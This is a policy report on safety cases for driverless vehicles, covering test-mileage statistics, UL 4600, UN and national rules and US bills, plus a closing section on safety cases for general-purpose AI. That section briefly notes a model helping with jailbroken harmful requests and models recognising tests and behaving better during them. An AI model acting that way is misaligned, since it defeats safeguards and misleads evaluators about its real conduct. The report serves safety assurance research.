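The most direct way to support a claim about deaths would be to drive until the numbers are conclusive. Let *p* be the probability of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough failure-free miles to make this chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

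Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at the think tank RAND calculated the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. According to GlobalSpec, they would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below the human rate.

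This test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, since it would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. A developer could continue the test after one death, but would then need to reach about 435 million miles in total without a second death.

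Even a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 20 months to cover 275 million miles, and the developer would probably have updated their software many times by then. Injury rates are easier to study. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles, or nine days of driving by the same fleet. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, since fatal crashes may have different causes.

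Developers therefore have to decide whether to launch without direct statistical evidence about deaths. They have to rely on simulations, engineering analysis, leading indicators and whatever road tests they can do, and argue that these predict a low death rate.

### Launching before the risk is known

Traditional safety engineering assumes that a product is safe enough when its first unit goes on sale and will need no further changes, apart from recalls. Koopman and Wagner doubt that developers can support such a claim for driverless cars that rely on machine learning. They propose "positive trust balance", which Wagner and Carlan's framework adopts. Under this approach, a developer may launch with a reasonable expectation that the risk is acceptable, despite considerable uncertainty, but must reduce that uncertainty quickly once the cars are in service.

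Testing and rigorous engineering support the initial expectation that the system is safe, and feedback from the road then improves confidence in it. A strong safety culture is meant to keep the developer committed to both the initial work and the feedback. The developer must respond to near misses rather than wait for several fatal crashes, as might happen with a traditional recall. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

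One objection is that this permits deployment before anyone knows the risk. Koopman and Wagner concede that, although the expected risk may be acceptable, there is a "non-negligible potential for higher than desired operational risk". Pedestrians would bear part of that risk without having agreed to it. The developer would gain from an early launch, and Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety.

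The benefits of early deployment don't fully answer this. Kalra and Groves, whose RAND study favoured deploying cars once they are modestly safer than people, assumed that the cars' safety at launch was perfectly known. Koopman and Wagner worry that a developer might have launched a more dangerous car by mistake.

A better answer is to limit the damage a mistake can do. Suppose a car is ten times as deadly as human drivers and the developer doesn't know it. The expected number of deaths is about 0.1 if the developer reviews the evidence after a pilot of 1 million miles, but about 11 if it expands to 100 million miles before looking carefully. Koopman and Wagner mention small pilots, but they set no limit on how uncertain a developer may be at launch or how fast the fleet may grow. Without such limits, the public has to trust the developer's judgement when the developer is most impatient.

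Still, requiring proof about death rates before launch would amount to a ban, since developers can collect enough miles only by deploying. Positive trust balance is reasonable if the developer commits in advance to thresholds for expanding, pausing and withdrawing the fleet, and if someone outside the company can check that it keeps to them. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) treats who decides, and on what data, as the most important ethical issue in deployment.

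### Live safety cases

Learning from a system's operation on the road helps little if nobody updates the safety case. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) warn in *OntoGSN* that maintaining a case through many changes takes substantial effort, which can deter developers or leave them with poorly managed cases that create false confidence. They built software that represents the case as linked data to make maintenance easier.

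Wagner and Carlan advocate "live" safety cases, in which the author links a claim to the place where the newest test result will appear instead of copying a result into the document. Software can then check whether the newest result still meets the claim's threshold and alert engineers if it does not. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, similarly link indicators to claims, assumptions, requirements and evidence, so that engineers can see which parts of the argument depend on a given indicator.

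The same links support change impact analysis, which identifies the claims that an update may have made false. Suppose a developer installs new camera software that detects pedestrians better at night but takes a tenth of a second longer. The developer would start with the test reports for the old software and mark the claims that rely on them, such as the claim about the night-time miss rate. The next step would be to follow the links upwards to the claim about hitting pedestrians, and sideways to any assumption about the camera software's speed. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels another 2.7 metres in that tenth of a second, so the braking team would have to recheck its stopping distances. Claims unaffected by the update, such as one about the door locks, would need no new work.

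UL 4600 also requires developers to consider whether an update affects the SPIs. If the new camera software misses pedestrians in different situations than the old software did, the old indicator may be measuring the wrong thing. Developers must record which version of the car each measurement came from, so that good results from an old version don't hide bad ones from the new version.

Impact analysis can find only the dependencies that somebody has recorded. This seriously limits its use for learned software, because training a network to recognize traffic cones may unintentionally change how it responds to pedestrians. After retraining, it is safest to assume that all the old test results for that network are out of date. The analysis can still save engineers from repeating work on other parts of the car.

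### Measuring confidence on the road

Some researchers have recently tried to link monitoring to claims more precisely. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) leaves marked placeholders in the argument for claims that engineers can check only after deployment. Some monitors test assumptions made during design, while others track a numerical confidence score for each claim. When something changes, engineers repeat only the checks for the affected claims.

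Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked out how such a score might respond to SPIs. Their example was a camera system that detects traffic cones in a simulated construction zone. In tests before deployment, it had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. The SPI divides the camera's images into groups of ten, and an image counts as a violation if the system misses at least half of the nearby cones. For each group with *r* acceptable images and *s* violations, the method calculates

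belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Three violations in a group of ten give a belief of 0.58 that the SPI holds, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If engineers added these ten results to the earlier ones, the success rate would fall only from 95.7% to 95.6%, so a sudden failure would barely show. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. In the simulation, confidence dropped immediately when the system missed cones, then slowly recovered. In a short night-time trial with little data, much uncertainty remained.

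The penalty makes the score more useful as a warning but less accurate as an estimate of risk, because it deliberately gives failures extra weight. The method also assumes that separate groups of images are independent, although a car approaching a badly placed cone may fail to detect it in several groups in a row. The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, whereas the developer of a real car would need another sensor or human reviewers to find what the camera missed.

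A good score can hide a problem that occurs only in certain conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) criticizes existing monitors for usually reporting only whether a constraint was violated, and for ignoring how often conditions such as rain or darkness arise. Data from a fleet that drives mostly in sunshine could produce high confidence in a camera that works badly in rain. Separating the data by weather would help, but the car may not always be able to classify borderline conditions such as drizzle.

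### Revising the standard

A violation may reveal a hazard that UL 4600 does not mention. The developer can repair its own safety case, but other developers will benefit only if they hear about the hazard or the standard is updated to cover it. The 2019 proposal for UL 4600 therefore called for feedback to the standard as well as to each safety case.

The first edition of ANSI/UL 4600 appeared in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. Seven task groups drafted changes for the second edition on safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors, object tracking, safe exit from the vehicle and terminology, according to *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* (2022). The new edition added a requirement that occupants can get out safely whenever they ask to, and it gave the independent assessor a larger role. Most of the other changes clarified existing ideas.

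The third edition, in March 2023, added heavy trucks. UL had begun a separate standard for them but found that trucks and cars were too similar to justify it, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. It also has more on what happens after an incident. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) lists new examples of vehicles left in unsafe positions after a crash, hazards from parts of the vehicle that switch on, and procedures for handling an incident safely. These additions look most like lessons from real incidents, although a committee could also have thought of them without any particular accident.

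In June 2026 the third edition of UL 4600 was still the most recent, although Koopman had expected a revision every year or two. The San Francisco blackout, the school bus recall and the freeway recall all happened after it was published. Its general requirements already cover much of what went wrong, but none of its prompt elements can draw on these events. UL 4600 also lets companies keep their safety cases and SPI violations private, so the committee can learn only from what companies volunteer, from recalls and from the incident reports that some laws require.

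## How laws specify the contents of a safety case

UL 4600 lets a developer choose its own risk limit, use its own employee as the independent assessor, and keep the whole case private. Lawmakers can take these choices away. They can set the top claim, list the topics the case must cover, name an official to judge it, and keep the vehicle off the road if the case fails. Five sets of public rules do or would do some of this, but only California's applied to companies by early December 2026.

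### Two ways to let a vehicle onto the market

Governments control the sale of new vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, the European and Japanese system, a manufacturer can't sell a type of vehicle until an authority approves it. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets every federal safety standard. The regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve vehicles in advance, but it can test those already on sale and order a recall.

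A safety case fits easily into type approval because an official already has to examine the manufacturer's documents. Under self-certification, the company that writes the argument also decides whether it is convincing. American states can add their own check because they control who may operate on their roads. California does this through permits.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Top claim | Topics | Who judges the case | If the case fails |
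|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Final since 24 June 2026; No. 185 takes effect in January 2027 | The system poses no unreasonable risk | Ability to perform the whole driving task; separate duties on safety management, testing and monitoring | A national approval authority under No. 185; national law decides under No. 26 | No approval under No. 185 |
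| California's autonomous vehicle rules | Final since 28 April 2026 and in use | In effect, the company is ready for the testing or service it applies for | Hardware, software, operational readiness | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No permit |
| SELF DRIVE Act (US bill) | Still in committee; a subcommittee approved it on 10 February 2026 | The system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury | Hardware and software, operational design domain, engineering methods, performance, crash response, warning signals, competencies | The manufacturer; NHTSA can request the case | The manufacturer may not sell a system without a conforming case |
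| BUILD America 250 Act (US bill, trucks and buses) | A committee approved it on 22 May 2026; no vote by the full House | The vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver | Hardware and software, operational design domain, hazard analysis, cybersecurity, competencies | The manufacturer, which certifies to the Department of Transportation | The manufacturer can't certify the vehicle |
| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but still needs secondary legislation; ten safety principles in draft since June 2026 | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Left to the principles and later regulations | The transport secretary | No authorisation |

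### The UN texts

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted one set of technical requirements in two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 works by type approval, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a text for countries to write into their own law, so it can also work with self-certification.

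The United States voted for the text, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The vote doesn't make it American law. Countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of the text, but a country that finds it can't may notify the forum and give its reasons, under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

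The top claim is that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft also required the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car makers' trade group. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

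The safety case is one of several duties listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), along with a safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring after release. In March, Japan's delegate told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, GlobalAutoRegs reports. An authority that doubts a case can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

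All this makes the authority's expertise important. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's rules on the competence of approval authorities also applied to an authority that receives another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. This spares small countries from hiring experts in machine learning, but it makes the safety of their roads depend on the granting authority's judgement. It also gives manufacturers a reason to apply wherever the examiners are least demanding.

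Before the UN texts, the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 set criteria for type-approval authorities to judge whether a manufacturer's "safety concept" deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. It also covered safety management, the validity of simulations and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. China, whose rules date from August 2026, told the January meeting that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

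### California's permits

California's rules cover cars and also heavy trucks, which the state previously excluded. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* describes three phases in which a company tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and then applies to offer a commercial service. The company must submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware and software and the company's operational readiness. It must also complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy ones.

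Completing the required mileage is very little evidence about harm, since at RAND's injury rate human drivers would cause only about 0.04 reported injuries in 50,000 miles. The test miles may expose crude faults, but most of the reasons to believe that the car is safe have to come from the safety case.

The main difference from the two federal bills is that an official has to rule on the safety case before the cars carry passengers, because the state grants the permit. But the DMV's approval isn't always the last step. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies still have to meet separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

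The rules also provide a way to notice when a safety case has become false. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that police can cite the company for a moving violation even if nobody is in the car. A single citation means little, but repeated citations for the same manoeuvre would be evidence against any claim that the car obeys traffic law, and the company couldn't keep that evidence private.

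### Two bills in Congress

#### The SELF DRIVE Act

U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case. The case would have to provide claims, arguments and evidence for "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This wording leaves the judgement with the company. NHTSA could request the case, but the bill doesn't require the agency to read or approve it before the vehicle goes on sale.

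The bill lists seven kinds of content, several of which are descriptions. A manufacturer would describe the brakes, steering, computers, sensors and backups, the operational design domain, and how the system performs each part of the driving task there. It would also list its engineering methods, including its hazard analyses. A manufacturer could provide all of this accurately for an unsafe car. The more demanding entries are an analysis of the system's performance, with the acceptance criteria the manufacturer used, and an explanation of how the vehicle meets each of the listed competencies, which include staying within the operational design domain, detecting pedestrians, coming to a safe stop and having a cybersecurity plan.

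The list is narrower than UL 4600's item, with no entry for remote staff, maintenance or monitoring after sale. A manufacturer could cover every entry without mentioning how many remote agents are on duty, although a shortage of agents left robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets during the blackout. A careful company might still have to include these topics to support the broad top claim.

The bill is stricter about updates, because it would require NHTSA to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 that requires a safety case for each version of the system. If the agency applied this to every software release, companies would need to maintain their safety cases continuously or update their cars less often.

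The introduced text also mistakenly requires the vehicle to meet the competencies in paragraph 5, which orders a report to Congress. The competencies are in paragraph 4. Lawmakers could easily fix this, and other details may change too, because Representative Gus Bilirakis has offered a replacement for the entire text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026).

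The bill's prospects are poor for now. It passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, and Smart Cities Dive quotes leading members of both parties saying it needs more time. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

#### The truck provisions

The BUILD America 250 Act is a transport bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. The section would cover vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry large numbers of passengers or hazardous materials, but not most robotaxis, according to Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then use a safety case to certify that they meet it, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

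The top claim would be that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Unlike "no unreasonable risk", this gives a reader something to compare the vehicle with. But the department would have to decide which drivers, roads and loads make a fair comparison, and its choices could greatly change the answer.

The bill also sets some requirements directly. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a human operator would have to be on board when a vehicle carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly carries children. A manufacturer therefore couldn't argue that a chlorine tanker or a school bus is safe enough without one. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would also count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

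Despite the title of that article, only a House committee has passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, and Congress will probably extend the existing transport law instead, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). The truck provisions may well return in 2027. Rick Larsen, who helped write the bill and will probably chair the committee, has said he doesn't want to start over.

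### Great Britain's safety principles

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act specifies little about the contents of a safety case. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, and must take published safety principles into account. The Act requires those principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them.

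A developer cannot show that the second aim is met with evidence about its own cars alone, because the aim also depends on effects such as passengers leaving buses for robotaxis. It makes sense for the government to take responsibility for this aim, since it can see the combined effect of all the fleets and sets transport policy.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026. It still has to write secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Shoosmiths expects developers to need robust safety cases. Until those documents are final, a developer knows roughly how safe its vehicle must be but not exactly what it will have to submit. Under the Act, unlike under UL 4600, a company can already commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding safety information.

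### An ambulance under five sets of rules

In March 2026, a robotaxi in Austin attempted a U-turn and stopped across the street in front of an ambulance. Each set of rules treats such an event differently.

The SELF DRIVE Act includes a competency that the system can "detect and respond to" anything nearby that matters for its driving, such as school buses, emergency vehicles and emergency workers. For pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the system must "respond appropriately". The entry on emergency vehicles omits "appropriately", so a car that detected an ambulance and responded by stopping in front of it would comply with the literal wording.

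This is probably loose drafting, because another competency is obeying state and local traffic law, and American states generally require drivers to pull over for a siren. But the bill also treats stopping as a way to reach safety. It defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car stopped sideways across a street could meet that definition.

The bill's competencies don't cover what happens after the stop. In Austin, a police officer got into the driver's seat and drove the robotaxi away. The bill would prevent NHTSA from requiring a steering wheel in vehicles designed to drive only by themselves, so an officer might have no way to drive one away. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, doesn't want to rely on officers for this. People arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", he said in an interview in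 Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

The truck bill's list is similar. According to FreightWaves, the competencies include recognizing emergency vehicles and school buses. A truck that recognizes an ambulance must also find room to move out of its way, which is harder for a 70-foot vehicle, so the department would need to add a requirement about clearing the road.

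Two clauses that the Alliance quotes from the UN draft bear on the problem. The first requires compliance with local traffic rules, which would include any rule about giving way to an ambulance. The second requires a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This clause would have forbidden the manoeuvre in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, but it could also leave a damaged car in an ambulance's path until someone with authority arrives. The Alliance objects that the clause seems to assume such a person will be close by, which is often untrue in the United States.

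California relies mainly on duties that apply regardless of what is in the safety case. Local officials can declare an electronic "do not enter" zone during an emergency. Cars inside it must leave immediately and others must stay out, and a company that doesn't comply may lose its permit, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to maintain a dedicated emergency response line, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. In Austin, a zone would have kept other robotaxis away from the shooting, but it would not have cleared the one already stuck halfway through its turn, because that car couldn't determine how to move.

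Great Britain's Act covers ambulances only through its general test of whether a car drives safely and legally. A car that blocks an ambulance may not be driving safely, but the requirement to drive legally adds less than it would in America because the Highway Code's rule on making way for emergency vehicles is mostly advice. The final principles and regulations will therefore matter more for ambulances than the Act itself.

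California's approach would probably have helped most that night, even though its zones are a rule about operations and not part of a safety case. The zones would also let a company make a concrete claim, such as that its cars leave a closed area within a minute, and support it with timed drills. That claim would be much easier to refute than one about "responding" to emergency vehicles.

### NHTSA's plan to test competencies

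On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop a different kind of rule, one that sets performance requirements for automated driving. According to the Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", which are things a vehicle must be able to do on the road, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also plans to find measurements that predict the safety outcomes associated with each competency.

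In a test for the ambulance example, a vehicle with lights and a siren might come up behind the car on a two-lane street, and the car would have to move out of its way within ten seconds in each of 20 runs (these numbers are invented). Any manufacturer could run this test on its own car, and NHTSA could later repeat it on a car from the fleet.

Twenty runs wouldn't reveal much about reliability. A car that fails in 5% of such encounters has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all twenty. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 runs without a failure. NHTSA could require that many, but even 300 runs on a straight street would not cover a car that meets the ambulance in the middle of a U-turn. The agency would need more tests for that, and for smoke, flares, hand signals and fire hoses.

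Measurements that predict real outcomes could partly solve this problem. If cars that do well in the siren test also blocked fewer ambulances in service, the test would deserve some trust even though it covers few situations. Establishing this will take time because it requires comparing test results with fleet data.

The rule itself is a long way off. The agenda entry listed an advance notice, which only invites comments on an idea, for October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) covers the agency's work up to 19 November and mentions no such notice. Morrison wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. Sidley Austin doubts this will happen in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), because even a proposed rule is far off.

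### Why self-certification suits tests

American law requires NHTSA to write federal motor vehicle safety standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety, and are stated in objective terms. In a 1972 dispute between Chrysler and the agency over crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court explained that "objective" means a test must be able to give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and compliance must depend on instrument readings, not anyone's opinion.

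Self-certification needs requirements that a manufacturer can check before the sale, because the manufacturer legally declares that its cars comply and may have to recall every one if it was wrong. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. In a braking test, for example, the company and the regulator can both measure the stopping distance, and they can measure it again if they disagree.

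A safety case offers no such certainty. Suppose a company argues from 400 staged encounters that its cars give way to ambulances, and declares the argument compelling. Two years later, an official at NHTSA reads it and finds it weak because every encounter took place in daylight. Both may be honest and competent, but they can't settle who is right by measurement, and the company could not have reliably predicted the official's opinion when it certified the car. Type approval avoids much of this difficulty because the authority gives its opinion before the car is sold, and the company can respond by collecting more evidence.

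The SELF DRIVE Act would let NHTSA prescribe "objective content requirements" for safety cases. A manufacturer can certify that a safety case contains a hazard analysis because this is close to a matter of fact, unlike whether the analysis is good. The bill could therefore make safety cases compatible with self-certification, mainly by reducing the legal question to whether all the parts are there. That would be an audit of form and coverage, but the most serious faults in a safety case usually lie in its reasoning and evidence. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, wrote that the bill would require a federal standard "very different from any of its predecessors", according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

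### What industry, advocates and regulators want

#### Industry

The Alliance supported the UN text but asked NHTSA to adapt it carefully to American law. It objected that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver". It considered some requirements impossible to meet, such as the clause that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked and cars need distance to stop. It also argued that a federal standard can't simply incorporate all traffic laws, because states and towns write them and many require discretion.

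The Alliance objected that safety cases regulate how a company works and not how its vehicle performs. The quality of a process depends on the people carrying it out and their judgement, and the Alliance believed that third-party review doesn't remove this subjectivity. It also complained that the UN text covers even the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulations, but never defines how much validation is "sufficient". A company could therefore face endless demands for more tests.

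These difficulties are real, but the Alliance's proposal is also hard to measure against. The Alliance would like NHTSA to base the requirements on "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than careful driving. American car makers are familiar with the phrase, and under it they could more easily argue that an accident was unavoidable. If the requirements compare systems with human drivers, researchers at least know what data to collect.

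Individual companies have been more enthusiastic about legislation. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* quotes statements from Tesla and Honda in support of the SELF DRIVE Act. The bargain is attractive to a manufacturer because it would judge its own safety case and, in exchange for making one, follow a single national framework instead of many state ones.

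#### Safety advocates

Brooks (2026), a safety advocate, told Congress that under the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, companies could start commercial service without telling the public and without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The objection also applies to the February text, which lets NHTSA see a safety case only if the agency asks. Brooks also warned that companies could hide the details of crashes, and that regulators wouldn't learn about problems that don't result in a crash. Such problems are often the earliest sign that a claim is false.

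Advocates have attacked the truck bill for similar reasons. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) describes it as paving the way for a rapid rollout of untested vehicles. This is somewhat unfair, since manufacturers would need a safety case and the department would first have to write the standard. But the bill would let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the strength of the testing would depend on that unwritten standard.

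In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a compromise, a programme called AV STEP that would include an independent assessment, with rules on the assessment's credibility and on the summary report (NHTSA, 2025). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked who would count as an acceptable third party, what evidence would be enough, and how the programme could fit with self-certification. According to Sidley Austin, NHTSA has since withdrawn the proposal, leaving no federal plan from that effort for an outside check of safety cases.

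#### Regulators

Regulators disagree mostly because their legal systems differ. The countries behind Regulation No. 185 already have authorities that approve vehicles, which can accept an argument and ask questions about it. NHTSA has to write standards that a manufacturer can apply alone. It nevertheless voted for the UN rules, and in October 2026 it submitted a paper to the UN's working group with potential chapters on safety cases, behavioural competencies and interactions with emergency responders, among other topics (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The agency evidently considers tests and safety cases compatible.

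The Alliance suggests a legal route to having both a test and a safety case. It distinguishes requirements that suit a federal safety standard from procedural, documentation and reporting duties, which NHTSA could put in an ordinary regulation. The siren test could then go into a standard, which would give manufacturers certainty about the test, and a regulation could require them to submit a safety case that explains, among other things, what the test leaves out.

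This wouldn't satisfy Brooks unless someone at NHTSA also read the safety case before the vehicles went into service. The agency couldn't review every software version with its present methods, but it could start with each company's first driverless service and with major expansions. Its process for exempting unusual driverless vehicles from existing standards is a partial model. The agency now permits limited operations first and can widen or change the terms as the technology develops. Reviewing the safety case at each of those steps would bring federal practice closer to California's without replacing self-certification for ordinary cars.

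## Applying the structure to general-purpose AI

The developer of a robotaxi knows that it will carry passengers on roads, whereas people use the same general-purpose AI model to write letters, fix software and ask about chest pains. The model may also work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself using software tools. Some developers now publish arguments that their models are safe enough, and researchers have proposed ways to turn such arguments into full safety cases.

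### What is missing without a vehicle

A robotaxi developer can exclude snow from the operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no natural equivalent of that domain, because its users choose the tasks. The developer can forbid some uses, but users can get around the rules with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a pre-release government test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the model helped with jailbroken versions of harmful requests. An agent with a single job is easier to confine. For example, a company can limit which accounts and files an invoice-processing agent can reach, and a safety case can refer to those limits.

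The list of hazards is also less settled. Nobody has accident records for the disasters that worry developers most, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues criticise work on safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable models, for concentrating almost exclusively on such large-scale risks and neglecting more immediate ones, such as a hospital relying on a model that makes up facts. A safety case that covered only one of these kinds of harm would be incomplete.

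A third difficulty hardly arises with cars. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose that *m* is the probability, before a test, that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Let *d* be the probability that the test exposes a misaligned model. If the test never raises a false alarm, then

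P(misaligned, given a pass) = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + 1 − m]

With *m* at 10% and *d* at 90%, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1.1%. If the model often recognises the test (evaluation awareness) and *d* is actually 30%, the probability after a pass is still about 7.2%. The test report would look the same in both cases, and the developer usually doesn't know *d*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised this problem as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests for unintended aims.

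Finally, model developers have few accepted standards to cite, whereas a brake engineer can cite ISO 26262 and its record. Much of the developers' evidence comes from evaluations, sets of test tasks that they often build themselves. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that the results can depend on details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice, and that existing evaluations can be hard to reproduce.

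*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what outsiders would need in order to check different types of safety claim. To check a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants, they would need the jailbreaks, the written principles behind the model's training, the scoring rules and a saved copy of the model. Developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and leave out the scoring rules. Withholding working jailbreaks is reasonable, but it is harder to see a good reason for keeping the scoring rules private.

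### The 2024 proposal

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. Each safety case would have four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

The scope replaces the operational design domain. It specifies the model, its safeguards and who can use it, then lists the assumptions, the excluded uses and the changes that would require a new case. In the paper's illustration, anyone with a free account can use the model. Users may discover how to make a model much more powerful after its release, which car makers don't usually have to plan for. The case therefore allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for additional training with up to 10% of the original computing power. Once improvements exceed either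 allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the scope will tend to be very broad and nobody can assess every scenario individually. If assurance becomes too difficult, developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications rather than for a general release. That would restore something like an operational design domain, but developers have a commercial reason to resist that restriction.

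The illustration's objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. By the formula for failure-free driving, demonstrating this directly would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the argument has to be indirect. Early cases would mostly use inability arguments, in which the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explains why a model below them is safe enough, and uses evaluations to show that the model is below them.

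An inability argument stops holding when models become more capable, as Buhl and colleagues expected. There are already signs of this in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies the company's strict biological safeguards partly by "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people, in a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A developer in this position has to argue that a capable model won't cause the harm, for instance because the model is trustworthy. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting such a claim.

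### York's single structure

Habli and colleagues at York want to use the same structure for both vehicles and general-purpose models. They call it the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has four levels, shown here with invented examples for a robotaxi and for a hospital assistant built on a general-purpose model.

| Level | What the developer argues | Robotaxi | Hospital assistant |
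|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed | No district bears most of the risk | Patients who speak little English get equally good care |
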